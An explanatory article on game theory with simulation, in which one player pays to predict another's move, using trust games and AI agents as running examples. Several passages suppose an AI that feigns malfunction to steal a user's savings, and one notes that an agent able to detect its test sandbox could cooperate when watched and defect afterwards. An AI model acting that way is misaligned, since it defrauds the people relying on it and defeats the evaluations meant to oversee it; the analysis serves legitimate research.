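# Game theory with simulation: paying to predict another player's move

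## How a simulation game works: the trust game

Game theory studies situations in which the best choice for one player depends on what the others choose. For most of the field's history, theorists had in mind people, or organisations in which people make the decisions, and nobody can run a person in advance to see what that person will do. But someone who has an AI agent's code can run a copy in a closed test environment, watch what it does, and then decide how to deal with the original. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model this as a two-player game in which one player may pay a fixed price to learn the other's move before choosing their own. They call this a simulation game.

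The model tests whether the option to predict another player's move lets players cooperate who otherwise would not. In some games it does, in others it benefits one player at the other's expense, and in some it leaves both worse off. The model resembles two older ones. Economists have studied commitment since the 1930s, using games in which one player moves first, in full view, and the other responds. Computer scientists have studied games between programs that read each other's code. In a simulation game, only one player can predict the other's move and must pay to do so, and the other player doesn't know whether this has happened.

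### The trust game without simulation

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. She could hand it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If Bobble has instructed the AI to cooperate, the money earns a profit of $50,000, which the two split evenly. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, the AI pretends to malfunction while Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out, and then nobody gains or loses anything. A payoff table sets this out, with Alice's payoff first in each cell and Bobble's second, in thousands of dollars:

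| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble writes its instructions before Alice decides, but she cannot see them, so the two may as well choose at the same moment.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. Alice's best response is to trust if Bobble cooperates, since 25 beats 0, and to walk out if Bobble defects, since 0 beats −100. If Alice trusts, Bobble's best response is to defect, which gives Bobble 150 instead of 25. If she walks out, Bobble's payoff is the same either way.

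Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with set probabilities, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting earns Alice an average of 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d. This is positive when d is below 1/5, so Alice would accept some risk of theft.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, Alice walks out, Bobble's strategy is to defect with probability at least 1/5 if trusted, and both get 0. If Alice trusted with even a small probability, Bobble's only best response would be to defect for certain, and Alice would then do better to walk out. Both would be better off if Alice trusted and Bobble cooperated, which would give them 25 each. Bobble can promise to cooperate, but if Alice believed the promise, Bobble would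 do better by defecting.

### Adding the option to simulate

Suppose Bobble shares some of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. The programmer's price is the simulation cost, c, which is 7 in the original example, meaning $7,000. Once Alice knows what the AI will do, her best response is to trust it if it will cooperate and walk out if it will defect. Simulating and then responding this way can therefore be added to the table as a single row.

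| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

The general definition does the same to any two-player game with finitely many actions, which becomes the base game. Write u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) for the payoffs when the simulator (here Alice) plays a and the simulated player (here Bobble) plays b. The simulation game is the base game with one more action, S, for the simulator, with payoffs

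- u₁(S, b) = u₁(a\*, b) − c
- u₂(S, b) = u₂(a\*, b)

where a\* is the simulator's best response to b. If the simulator has several equally good responses and the simulated player cares which one she picks, the definition also needs a rule for breaking the tie. The trust game has no such ties. The cost c can be negative, which means that somebody pays the simulator to look.

This definition makes some strong assumptions. The prediction is never wrong, and it reveals the exact action, including the result of any coin that the simulated player tosses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) relaxes the assumption about coin tosses. The simulator also always best-responds to what she has seen, so Alice cannot demand a bigger share from Bobble by threatening to walk out on an honest AI. Finally, only one player can simulate the other.

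The most important assumption is that the AI cannot tell whether it is in the sandbox, or at least cannot act on the difference. Otherwise, it would cooperate in the test and steal afterwards, and Alice's fee would be wasted. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to guarantee as AI agents grow more capable. They also point out that Bobble could cheat more simply, by handing over fake code or changing the code after sharing it.

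### Finding the cooperative equilibrium

Alice simulating and Bobble cooperating is not a stable outcome. If Bobble is certain to cooperate, Alice already knows what a simulation would show, so she does better to save the fee and trust blindly. But if she trusts blindly, Bobble does better to defect. And if Bobble is certain to defect, Alice walks out without simulating, as she would if simulation were unavailable.

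In the remaining equilibrium, both players randomise. A player will mix two actions only if they have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would drop the worse one. This gives one equation for each player.

If Bobble defects with probability d, Alice earns an average of 25 − 125d by trusting blindly. If she simulates, she earns 25 when Bobble cooperates and 0 when it defects, minus the fee c, for an average of 25(1 − d) − c. The two averages are equal when 100d = c, or d = c/100. With a fee of 7, Bobble defects 7% of the time.

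Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates, because she ends up trusting either way. Defecting earns 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. If t is the probability of blind trust, the two options have the same expected payoff when 150t = 25, so t = 1/6 and Alice simulates the other 5/6 of the time. Equivalently, defecting gains Bobble an extra 125 if Alice trusts blindly and loses 25 if she simulates, so the expected gain from defecting is zero when she simulates with probability 125/(125 + 25) = 5/6.

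Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 1.25c, and Bobble's is 25. At c = 7, Alice earns 16.25 and Bobble earns 25, whereas both earned nothing without simulation. Bobble does as well as if it could have committed to honesty, and Alice bears the whole loss from the mistrust. She gives up 8.75 at this price, of which about 5.83 pays the programmers' fees. Half of the rest comes from the times she trusts Bobble without simulating it and loses her savings (a little over 1% of the time), and the other half comes from the deals she turns down because the simulation showed that the AI would defect.

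This equilibrium holds as long as Alice's payoff, 25 − 1.25c, is at least the 0 she would get by walking out, so c can be at most 20.

### What the price of looking changes

The cutoff at 20 follows from a general result about the value of information, which is how much the simulator would gain from knowing the other player's move, before subtracting the simulation cost c. It equals the average payoff she would get by best-responding to each of the other player's actions, minus the payoff of the best single action she could choose without knowing the move. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulating improves on her best alternative by exactly the value of information minus c. She therefore never simulates if the value of information is below c, and always simulates if it is above c. If she simulates only some of the time, the value of information must equal c.

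In the trust game, the value of information is 100d when d, the probability that Bobble defects, is at most 1/5. In this range Alice would otherwise trust blindly, so each percentage point of defection makes looking worth one more unit (a thousand dollars). Above 1/5 she would otherwise walk out, so looking is worth only what she would gain from the honest deals it lets her find, 25(1 − d), which shrinks as d grows. The value peaks at 20 when d = 1/5, so it is never worth Alice paying more than that to look, however Bobble behaves.

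Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often but does not make Alice simulate more. When the cost falls from 15 to 1, Bobble's rate of defection falls from 15% to 1%, while Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time. This happens because each player's mix has to keep the *other* player indifferent. Alice's rate of simulation has to balance Bobble's temptation to defect, and her fee does not affect Bobble's payoffs. Bobble's rate of defection has to make simulation worth its cost to Alice, so it falls when the cost does.

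The same pattern holds in every simulation game, with some caveats. Every base game has a finite number of cost levels, called breakpoints, at which the equilibria can change in kind. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, an equilibrium can be followed as c changes by keeping the simulator's strategy fixed and changing the simulated player's probabilities linearly. The trust game has breakpoints at 0 and 20, but Kovařík and colleagues construct games with n actions per player and at least 2ⁿ breakpoints.

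If the simulation cost c is below the first positive breakpoint and the game has generic payoffs, every equilibrium is either pure or has each player mixing just two actions, much as Alice and Bobble do. Generic payoffs means roughly that no two numbers in the table are equal or stand in a special relation. Finding all of these equilibria takes time proportional to the number of cells in the table. Without generic payoffs, neither result is guaranteed, and a simulation game can be as hard to solve as any other game.

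At the extremes the cost settles the matter by itself. With a subsidy, c below 0, simulating beats every other action whatever Bobble does. Alice always looks, Bobble knows it, and the game turns into one of open commitment: Bobble in effect moves first in plain view and picks the action that serves it best given Alice's response. Here that means cooperating. At the other end, simulation is useless once its cost exceeds the gap between the simulator's highest possible payoff and the payoff she can guarantee herself. The gap is 25 in the trust game, though simulation has already dropped out of the equilibria at 20. The full picture, following Kovařík and colleagues, is this:

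| Simulation cost | Equilibrium with simulation | Equilibria in which Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Alice always simulates, Bobble always cooperates | None |
| Between 0 and 20 | Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with 1/6; Bobble defects with probability c/100 | Bobble cooperates with probability at most c/25 |
| Above 20 | None | Bobble cooperates with probability at most 4/5 |

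In the right-hand column, Alice expects Bobble to defect for certain. A simulation would only confirm this, so she walks out without paying for one, and Bobble then has nothing to gain by cooperating. This remains an equilibrium at every simulation cost c of 0 or more. In general, an equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when c is at least as large as its value of information, which is 0 when Bobble is certain to defect. Simulation therefore makes cooperation possible in the trust game but does not guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of trust games, where cooperation is again possible but not guaranteed.

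The bad equilibrium, in which mutual distrust leads Alice to walk out, is easier to escape when simulation costs less. Suppose Alice believes that some firms are honest whatever the incentives and that all the others would defect. Simulating then earns her 25 times the honest share, minus the cost c. It is worthwhile if the honest share is above 28% when c is 7, or above 4% when c is 1. Once she simulates often enough, the other firms have a reason to cooperate too. When c is exactly 0, the walk-out equilibrium still exists, but any chance of honesty would make simulating worthwhile. This is a reason to lower the cost, even though doing so leaves Alice's equilibrium rate of simulation unchanged.

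### An economic precedent: paying to watch a leader

Economists had studied much of this structure earlier, in work on commitment. Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, one that commits first to a large output can earn more than it would if both chose at once, because its rival sees the large output and cuts back. The extra profit is the value of commitment, and it seems to depend on the rival seeing the move. In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Várdy (2004) asked what happens when the rival must pay a small fee to see it.

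Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain why the value of commitment disappears completely in pure-strategy equilibria, however small the fee for observing the leader's move. In such an equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so has no reason to pay to see it. But a leader whose move nobody watches cannot use it to influence the follower, and might as well be choosing at the same time. The same argument ruled out guaranteed cooperation between Alice and Bobble.

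When the fee is low enough, Várdy's games also have a mixed-strategy equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) illustrates this with a simplified duopoly in which each firm has two possible outputs. If the firms choose at the same time, both earn 6. If the leader can openly commit to a large output, the follower gives way, and the leader earns 7 and the follower 2. Suppose the follower must pay a small fee, e, to see the leader's choice. In one equilibrium, the follower never looks and both firms still earn 6. In another, the leader produces the large output except with probability e/2, and the follower looks 3/4 of the time and otherwise assumes the output is large. The leader then earns 7, just as under open commitment. As with Bobble, a lower fee makes the leader deviate less often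 but doesn't change how often the follower looks.

This rescue works only if the leader is willing to randomise. Morgan and Várdy (2005) study contests in which rivals choose, from a continuous range, how much effort to spend on winning a prize such as a monopoly concession. The leader in these contests always has a single best level of effort, so she never randomises. The follower therefore never pays to look, and commitment is worthless at any positive fee. Morgan and Várdy (2013) extend the finding to several standard models of competition between firms. The theorems about simulation games assume finite sets of actions, so they don't cover the case where Bobble can skim any amount.

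Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that these negative results describe much of real life. The results require a follower who is completely certain of the leader's behaviour without having seen it. In practice there is nearly always some doubt about the other side's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and any doubt that bears on the follower's choice gives observing the leader some value. The trust game supports this. Its mixed equilibrium can seem contrived, since Bobble is indifferent and has no reason to defect exactly 7% of the time. But suppose instead that 10% of firms are crooks who would steal in any case. Knowing which kind of firm she faces is then worth 10 to Alice, more than the fee of 7. There is now an equilibrium without randomizing, in which she always simulates and all the firms that aren't crooks cooperate.

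Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested the theory on human players in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report the result, leaders kept the value of commitment when observation cost little and lost it when observation was expensive. Experiments by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller had similar results on a related problem, in which the follower sees the leader's move without paying but with occasional errors. When errors were rare, followers mostly responded to what they saw, and leaders took advantage by often choosing the large output. These games were about quantities and market power and didn't involve trust, but the results count against the pure-strategy prediction that a small obstacle to observation is enough to destroy commitment.

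## When the option to predict helps, and whom it harms

Alice and Bobble fail to cooperate only because Alice has no reason to trust Bobble. If Bobble could bind itself to honesty, it would, and Alice would then gladly hand over her savings. Kovařík and colleagues define a class of games with this structure and prove that cheap simulation makes cooperation possible in all of them. Outside that class, the option to simulate can be useless or harmful.

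### Generalised trust games

A generalised trust game is a base game in which every pure-commitment equilibrium is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium results when the players choose at the same time. A pure-commitment equilibrium results when the simulated player first commits openly to one action and the simulator best-responds. The trust game qualifies because the players each get 25 with commitment and 0 in every Nash equilibrium.

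It matters which player can simulate. If Bobble could simulate Alice, the relevant commitment would be hers. She would commit to walking out, because Bobble would rob her if she committed to trust. Both would get 0, the same as without commitment, so the game is not a generalised trust game when the roles are reversed.

Besides the definition, the main theorem requires that when the simulator has several equally good replies to an action, her choice among them does not affect the other player's payoff. This holds automatically if no two payoffs in the table are equal. Under these conditions, for every sufficiently low simulation cost c, the simulation game has a simulation equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the base game.

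### How the proof finds the equilibrium

The proof starts from a baseline in which the simulated player makes his best commitment, b, and the simulator plays her best response to it, a. The proof assumes that this baseline is better than any Nash equilibrium of the base game, so the baseline cannot itself be one. At least one player would therefore gain by deviating, and it isn't the simulator, since a is already her best response to b. So the simulated player must have a deviation, d, that gives him a higher payoff than b as long as she keeps playing a. But if she predicts d and responds to it, d gives him a lower payoff than b, because b was his best commitment.

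How tempting d is depends on what he gains if she misses it and what he loses if she catches it. Kovařík and colleagues call the ratio of the two the attractiveness ratio:

r = (u₂(a, d) − u₂(a, b)) / (u₂(a, b) − u₂(a′, d))

where a′ is the simulator's best response to d. If she simulates with probability p and otherwise plays a, the deviation brings him the gain with probability 1 − p and the loss with probability p. These balance when p = r/(1 + r). If he has several tempting deviations, she has to simulate often enough to deter the one with the highest ratio, and that is enough to deter the rest.

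In the trust game the gain is 125 and the loss is 25, so r = 5 and Alice simulates with probability 5/6, as before.

He deviates just often enough to make her indifferent between looking and not looking. Let L be what she loses by playing a against d instead of her best response. Looking costs her c and saves her L whenever he deviates, so she is indifferent when he deviates with probability c/L. In the trust game L is 100, which gives c/100. The condition about ties ensures that L is above zero. If a were also a best response to d, he would get the same payoff from d whether or not she looked, but d has to give him different payoffs in those two cases.

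As c falls towards zero, so does the probability that the simulated player deviates, and the outcome approaches the baseline. By definition, the baseline gives both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium of the base game, so for a small enough c the simulation equilibrium does too. The simulated player earns exactly what he would by committing, and the simulator bears the loss from the remaining mistrust.

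The outcome changes if the simulated player has several equally good commitments that call for different replies. Kovařík and colleagues give a variant of the trust game with two incompatible ways to cooperate. Each player gets 25 if Alice's form of trust matches Bobble's form of cooperation, and each loses 999 if it doesn't. Bobble can choose between the two by tossing a coin. Alice then gains nothing by trusting without simulating, because she wouldn't know which form of trust to use. She therefore simulates every time, as long as the fee is below 25, so Bobble never defects.

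The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. It also doesn't cover games with a continuous range of actions, where even a small fee can eliminate the value of commitment. Morgan and Vardy find that this loss depends on perfect rationality, and that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes but are less likely to make those that would lower their payoffs more.

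### Why one-sided prediction fails in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of two players who would both gain from cooperating but don't. In the version below, Alice can simulate Bob, and her payoff is listed first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice simulates** | 5 − c, 0 | 1 − c, 1 |

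Alice's best response is to defect whether she foresees that Bob will defect or cooperate, since defecting against a cooperator gives her 5 instead of 3. Simulating Bob is therefore the same as defecting and paying c. The information has no value to her whatever Bob does, so at any positive cost she doesn't simulate, and both players defect.

The definition gives the same answer. If Bob committed openly to cooperating, Alice would defect and he would get 0, so his best commitment is to defect. Both players then defect and get 1 each, which is also the Nash equilibrium. Even paying Alice to predict Bob's move would not help, because she would still defect.

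Bob has as much reason to distrust Alice as she has to distrust him, and her ability to predict him does not reassure him. It would help if she could promise to cooperate whenever she foresaw cooperation, but the model assumes that she best-responds to the move she predicts. Programs that can read or run each other can make this kind of conditional promise.

### Games in which only one player gains

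More information never hurts a person deciding alone, because they can ignore it, but this reasoning fails with two players. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir, 1997) shows through examples that information can benefit everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. All four cases occur in simulation games, and the trust game is an example in which both players benefit.

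Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an example of the second. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. Bob pays Alice 1 if the numbers match, and she pays him 1 if they don't. Without simulation, she matches his number a tenth of the time and loses 0.8 per round on average. If she can pay 1.5 to simulate him, she does so every round and always wins, which leaves her with −0.5 after the fee. Bob goes from winning 0.8 per round to losing 1. Alice gains only 0.3 of the 1.8 that Bob loses, and the other 1.5 goes to whoever runs the simulation.

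Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, the option to simulate never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off, whatever simulation costs. The simulator can always choose not to simulate, so she never gets less than the base game guarantees her. If she does simulate, her best response to the other player's move is also the worst one for him.

The commitment game is an example of the third case, where only the simulated player gains:

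| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 2 − c, 1 | 1 − c, 2 |

Without simulation, Bob does better by playing left whatever Alice does. Alice therefore plays down, so she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. Bob would like to commit to playing right, because Alice would then play up, and he would get 2 while she got only 1.

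The option to simulate lets him do this. In the new equilibrium the baseline is up and right, and Bob is tempted to play left. He gains 1 if Alice misses it and loses 1 if she catches it, so r is 1 and she simulates half the time. She loses 2 if she misses it, so Bob plays left with probability c/2. He earns 2 and she earns 1 − c/2, down from 2 in the base game. This equilibrium exists for every c up to 2/3.

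Alice can't get her 2 back just by choosing not to simulate, because Bob has already changed what he does. If she went back to playing down while Bob nearly always played right, she would earn only c on average. To recover the 2, both players would have to return to the old equilibrium together. That equilibrium still exists when c is zero or more, though at zero it is fragile, since even a slight chance that Bob will play right makes simulating worthwhile. A subsidy removes the equilibrium. If somebody paid Alice 0.5 for each simulation, she would always simulate and earn 1.5, less than the 2 she would earn if simulation were impossible.

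Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain losses of this kind by separating what a player knows from what her rival knows about her. In their duopoly, described in the previous section, the follower earns 6 if the firms choose at the same time, and 2 if the leader knows that she will see its output. In a variant, chance decides whether she sees the leader's output, and the leader knows only the odds. If she has at least a 3/4 chance of seeing it, the leader produces the large output and she earns 2, even when she turns out not to see it. If the chance is 2/3 or less, she earns 6 either way. So her loss comes from the leader's belief that she is probably watching. Alice has the same problem in the commitment game.

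In some games, the effect of simulation depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game has two equilibria that each favour a different driver, and a mixed one that is worse for both. Subsidised simulation leaves only the equilibrium that favours the simulated driver, who keeps going because the simulator will foresee it and swerve. The simulator is worse off if she would otherwise have won, but better off if the two would have ended up in the mixed equilibrium.

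### A password that the simulator can predict

In the joint project game, simulation harms both players. Alice proposes a start-up that would earn her and Bob 100 each. If Bob accepts, he puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password, which Alice can try to guess. A correct guess gives her 200 and leaves Bob with −10, while a wrong one sends her to prison, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try, and the partnership goes ahead.

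A simulation that reveals Bob's exact choices also reveals his password. If Alice simulates Bob and then steals, she earns 200 − c, which is more than 100 whenever c is below 100. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that Bob will expect this and turn her down.

Bob can't refuse Alice every time, or she would have no reason to pay for the simulation. If a refusal leaves both with nothing and simulation costs c, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which Bob accepts with probability c/100 and Alice simulates with probability 10/11. On average, Bob then earns 0 and Alice earns c. If simulation costs 1, a partnership worth 100 to each of them goes ahead only 1% of the time. Both would be better off if simulation cost more than 100.

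Simulation does harm here because it reveals too much. Alice can trust Bob without predicting his move, and simulating him only tells her something he had good reason to keep private. If simulation revealed only the probabilities of Bob's actions, he could protect himself by picking the password at random. A company with trade secrets faces a similar problem, since it may want to show that its AI is honest without revealing everything the AI will do.

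*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* points out that the simulated player may have some control over the price. Bob can make his AI easier to analyse if he wants Alice's trust, or obscure its design if they are adversaries. This control should prevent some of the harm in zero-sum games and in the joint project, where Bob wants simulation to be expensive. It makes things worse for Alice in the commitment game, where Bob gains from cheap simulation. He probably can't push the price to zero or below, though, because Alice would be tempted to simulate carelessly and keep part of the subsidy.

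### When an intermediate price is best

The examples so far favour either cheap simulation or none. Kovařík and colleagues combine two of them into a game in which both players do best with a price in between. Alice and Bob can each walk out, which gives both 0. If both stay, Bob decides what they play:

- In the guessing game, Alice has to guess a number that Bob has picked from a very large range. She wins 150 from him if she is right and loses 150 to him if she is wrong.
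- In the joint project, each earns 100 if Alice behaves. If she steals Bob's share by predicting his password, she gets 200.

Without simulation, Bob would choose the guessing game and almost certainly win, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. If simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game and also rob Bob in the joint project, so Bob walks out and both again get nothing.

Simulating costs Alice 101, so it isn't worth using for theft, which gains her only 100. If Bob has chosen the guessing game, though, simulating is well worth the cost, because it turns a loss of 150 into a win of 150. Alice must decide whether to simulate before she knows which game Bob has chosen, so both players again randomise.

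Suppose Bob gets 0 when Alice robs him, the value that fits the paper's solution. If she simulates with probability p, he earns 100(1 − p) from the joint project and 150(1 − p) − 150p from the guessing game. These are equal at p = 1/4, where he earns 75. If Bob chooses the guessing game with probability q, Alice earns 100(1 − q) − 150q by trusting him blindly and 200(1 − q) + 150q − c by simulating at cost c. These are equal at q = (c − 100)/200. When c is 101, q is 1/200 and Alice earns 98.75. The paper prints 1/400 for q, apparently an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect its conclusion.

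Both players therefore do far better than the 0 they get when simulation is free or impossible. The same equilibrium holds for any cost between 100 and 180, but Alice's payoff falls steadily as the cost rises.

Bob earns 75 instead of 100 because Alice robs him whenever she simulates and finds that he has chosen the joint project. He would benefit from having more to lose in the guessing game. If his loss there were 350 instead of 150, Alice would need to simulate only 1/8 of the time to deter him, and he would earn 87.5.

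### How hard it is to tell these cases apart

For small games like these, working out the effect of simulation takes a few lines of algebra. For large games, part of the work is still easy if the payoffs are generic and simulation is cheap, because finding every equilibrium of the simulation game then takes time linear in the size of the payoff table. The method follows the structure of the proof above. It lists the pairs of actions that could serve as a baseline, and there are no more of these pairs than either player has actions. For each pair, it considers at most two deviations, the most tempting one for a player who hopes to go unobserved and the most tempting one for a player who hopes to be seen. It then solves the resulting small game and checks that neither player would rather do something else.

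Kovařík and colleagues take this to mean that, with generic payoffs, one can determine with little computation whether simulation helps. That seems right if one already knows how the players behave without simulation. Otherwise the comparison is incomplete, because the algorithm only covers play with simulation, and the base game may have a vast number of equilibria. Suppose two people want to meet in Paris and each has to pick a café without consulting the other. For every shortlist of cafés, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random from that list. With 30 cafés, there are more than a billion such equilibria.

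Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every Nash equilibrium of the base game. This means the problem is at least as hard as every yes-or-no question for which a "no" always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, any algorithm that solves the problem will take impractically long on some large games.

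The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium that gives the first player more than some amount x, which was already known to be hard. It then builds a larger game around that one, in which simulation always gives her exactly x and gives the other player more than he could get in the original game. The outcome with simulation is therefore easy to find, but it is an improvement for both players only if the original game has no equilibrium that gives her more than x, and determining that means solving the hard problem.

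Recognising a generalised trust game can be just as hard, because the definition also requires a comparison with every Nash equilibrium. In practice, one would have to rely on knowledge of the situation. In the example of Alice and Bobble, it is clear that nobody will hand over savings to a firm that is free to steal them.

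## When the other player can randomise unpredictably

In the joint project game, the partnership fails because Alice learns Bob's randomly drawn password by simulating him. A real AI agent might prevent this by using randomness that nobody outside can reproduce, such as the output of a device that measures a quantum process. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, by Kovařík, Conitzer, Nathaniel Sauerberg and Lewis Hammond, studies simulation games in which the simulator can't predict the other player's random choices. This makes Bob's secrets safer, but it also makes it harder for him to earn Alice's trust.

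### What the simulator learns

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and Bob sends a robot to play for him. He could build one robot that picks among the three moves at random when the game starts. Or he could build one robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and pick one of them at random to send. An opponent who can't look inside the robot has no reason to care which method he uses.

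Alice can pay to analyse the robot, but not Bob. Pure-strategy simulation, the kind in the previous sections, shows her the robot's exact move, so she wins every time against either method. Mixed-strategy simulation shows her only the probability of each move. That is enough to beat a robot that always plays rock. If the robot randomises internally, she learns only that each move has a probability of 1/3, which doesn't help her.

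More formally, let σ be the robot's mixed strategy. The two kinds of simulation give Alice these payoffs:

- Pure-strategy simulation: the average, over the actions b that σ may produce, of her payoff from the best response to b, minus c.
- Mixed-strategy simulation: her average payoff from the single action that does best against σ as a whole, minus c.

If several replies are equally good for Alice, the model assumes that she picks the one Bob prefers.

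Bob can now randomise both inside a robot and in his choice of robot. He has infinitely many robots to choose from, but Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that an analysis needs to consider only finitely many. Most of these are borderline robots, which lie exactly where Alice's best response changes.

Every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium at any positive simulation cost. Bob can put his whole equilibrium strategy into one robot, and Alice, who already expects that strategy, would learn nothing by paying to see it. With pure-strategy simulation, a base-game equilibrium remains an equilibrium only if the cost is at least the value of information.

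### Shading in the trust game

The trust game in this paper has slightly different payoffs from the one in the first section. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, on which he makes a $40,000 profit. If his robot cooperates, each gets $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Both get nothing if Alice walks out. Simulation costs $2,000.

With pure-strategy simulation, this game works as before. Bob defects 2% of the time, Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise trusts him without simulating, and they earn 17.6 and 20.

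With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob has a new incentive to steal occasionally. Suppose he replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice analyses the new robot, she will still trust it, because a 1% risk of theft is too small to make her walk away. Pure-strategy simulation would have caught the robot whenever it was about to steal.

If Bob's robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it earns Alice 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 on average. At q = 85% this equals 2, just enough to cover her fee. But she has already paid the fee by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, so she will trust any robot that earns her at least 0 on average. Bob can therefore lower q to 100/120, or about 83.3%. His own average payoff from being trusted rises from 20 to 33.3.

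This is better for Bob whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly, so as long as she does either, he never sends a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. Alice therefore can't profit from trusting any robot he would send, and simulating would only lose her the fee. She stops simulating, and the game becomes the original trust game, in which she walks out and both get 0.

So the theorem about generalised trust games from the previous section fails for mixed-strategy simulation, even in the simplest example. Bob's freedom to randomise harms him. If he could prove, before Alice decides whether to pay, that his robot can't randomise, they would again earn 17.6 and 20.

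### Robots that see the move they answer

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues prove that this failure extends to every finite game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. In these games, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every Nash equilibrium of the base game. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both players.

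In the proof, Bob's robot can respond differently to each of Alice's moves. Let v be the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the robot does. Bob chooses the move he wants Alice to make and programs the robot to respond to it so that she gets exactly v. He programs it to respond to every other move in the way that is best for him and worst for her. If Alice paid c to simulate the robot, she would get v − c. She can get v without simulating, so she never simulates.

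The trust game meets the theorem's condition even though the players formally choose at the same time. The robot's choice matters only if Alice trusts it, so the game is equivalent to one where the robot chooses after seeing that she has. The condition probably covers many real uses of AI agents. For example, an agent that manages Alice's savings will usually know how much she has handed over.

### Partial trust

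Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice has two ways to trust Bob, one safer than the other, and the robot can't tell which she has chosen. In the paper's example, she can secretly register the business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. This halves the profits and reduces what the robot can steal to a quarter.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
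| **Alice chooses the safer option** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, defecting is still Bob's best response to either kind of trust, so Alice walks out.

With simulation, Bob again wants to lower his robot's cooperation rate, but he can't lower it as far. If the robot defects with probability d, full trust earns Alice 20 − 120d and partial trust earns her 10 − 35d. These are equal at d = 10/85, where the robot cooperates with probability 75/85, or about 88.2%. The paper prints this fraction as 75/10, leaving out part of the denominator. Below that rate, Alice switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. At the threshold, full trust earns her about 5.9, because Bob has to match what she could get from partial trust.

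In the equilibrium the paper describes, Bob usually sends this threshold robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice either simulates the robot or partially trusts it without simulating. If she simulates, she fully trusts the threshold robot and walks out on the one that always defects.

| | Threshold robot | Always-defect robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice simulates** | 5.9 − c, 29.4 | −c, 0 |
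| **Alice trusts partially** | 5.9, 11.8 | −25, 25 |

Simulating costs Alice c. It gains her nothing against the threshold robot and saves her 25 against the always-defect robot. She is indifferent between simulating and not simulating when Bob sends the always-defect robot with probability c/25, which is 8% when c is 2.

If Alice simulates with probability p, the threshold robot earns Bob 29.4p + 11.8(1 − p), and the always-defect robot earns him 25(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal when p = 9/29, or about 31%. On average, Alice then earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

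Neither player can do better by changing alone. If Alice trusted fully without simulating, she would lose 2.6 on average, because Bob's robots together defect almost 19% of the time. Bob could switch to a robot that cooperates only 71.4% of the time, the lowest rate at which Alice would still trust it partially, but he would earn only 14.3.

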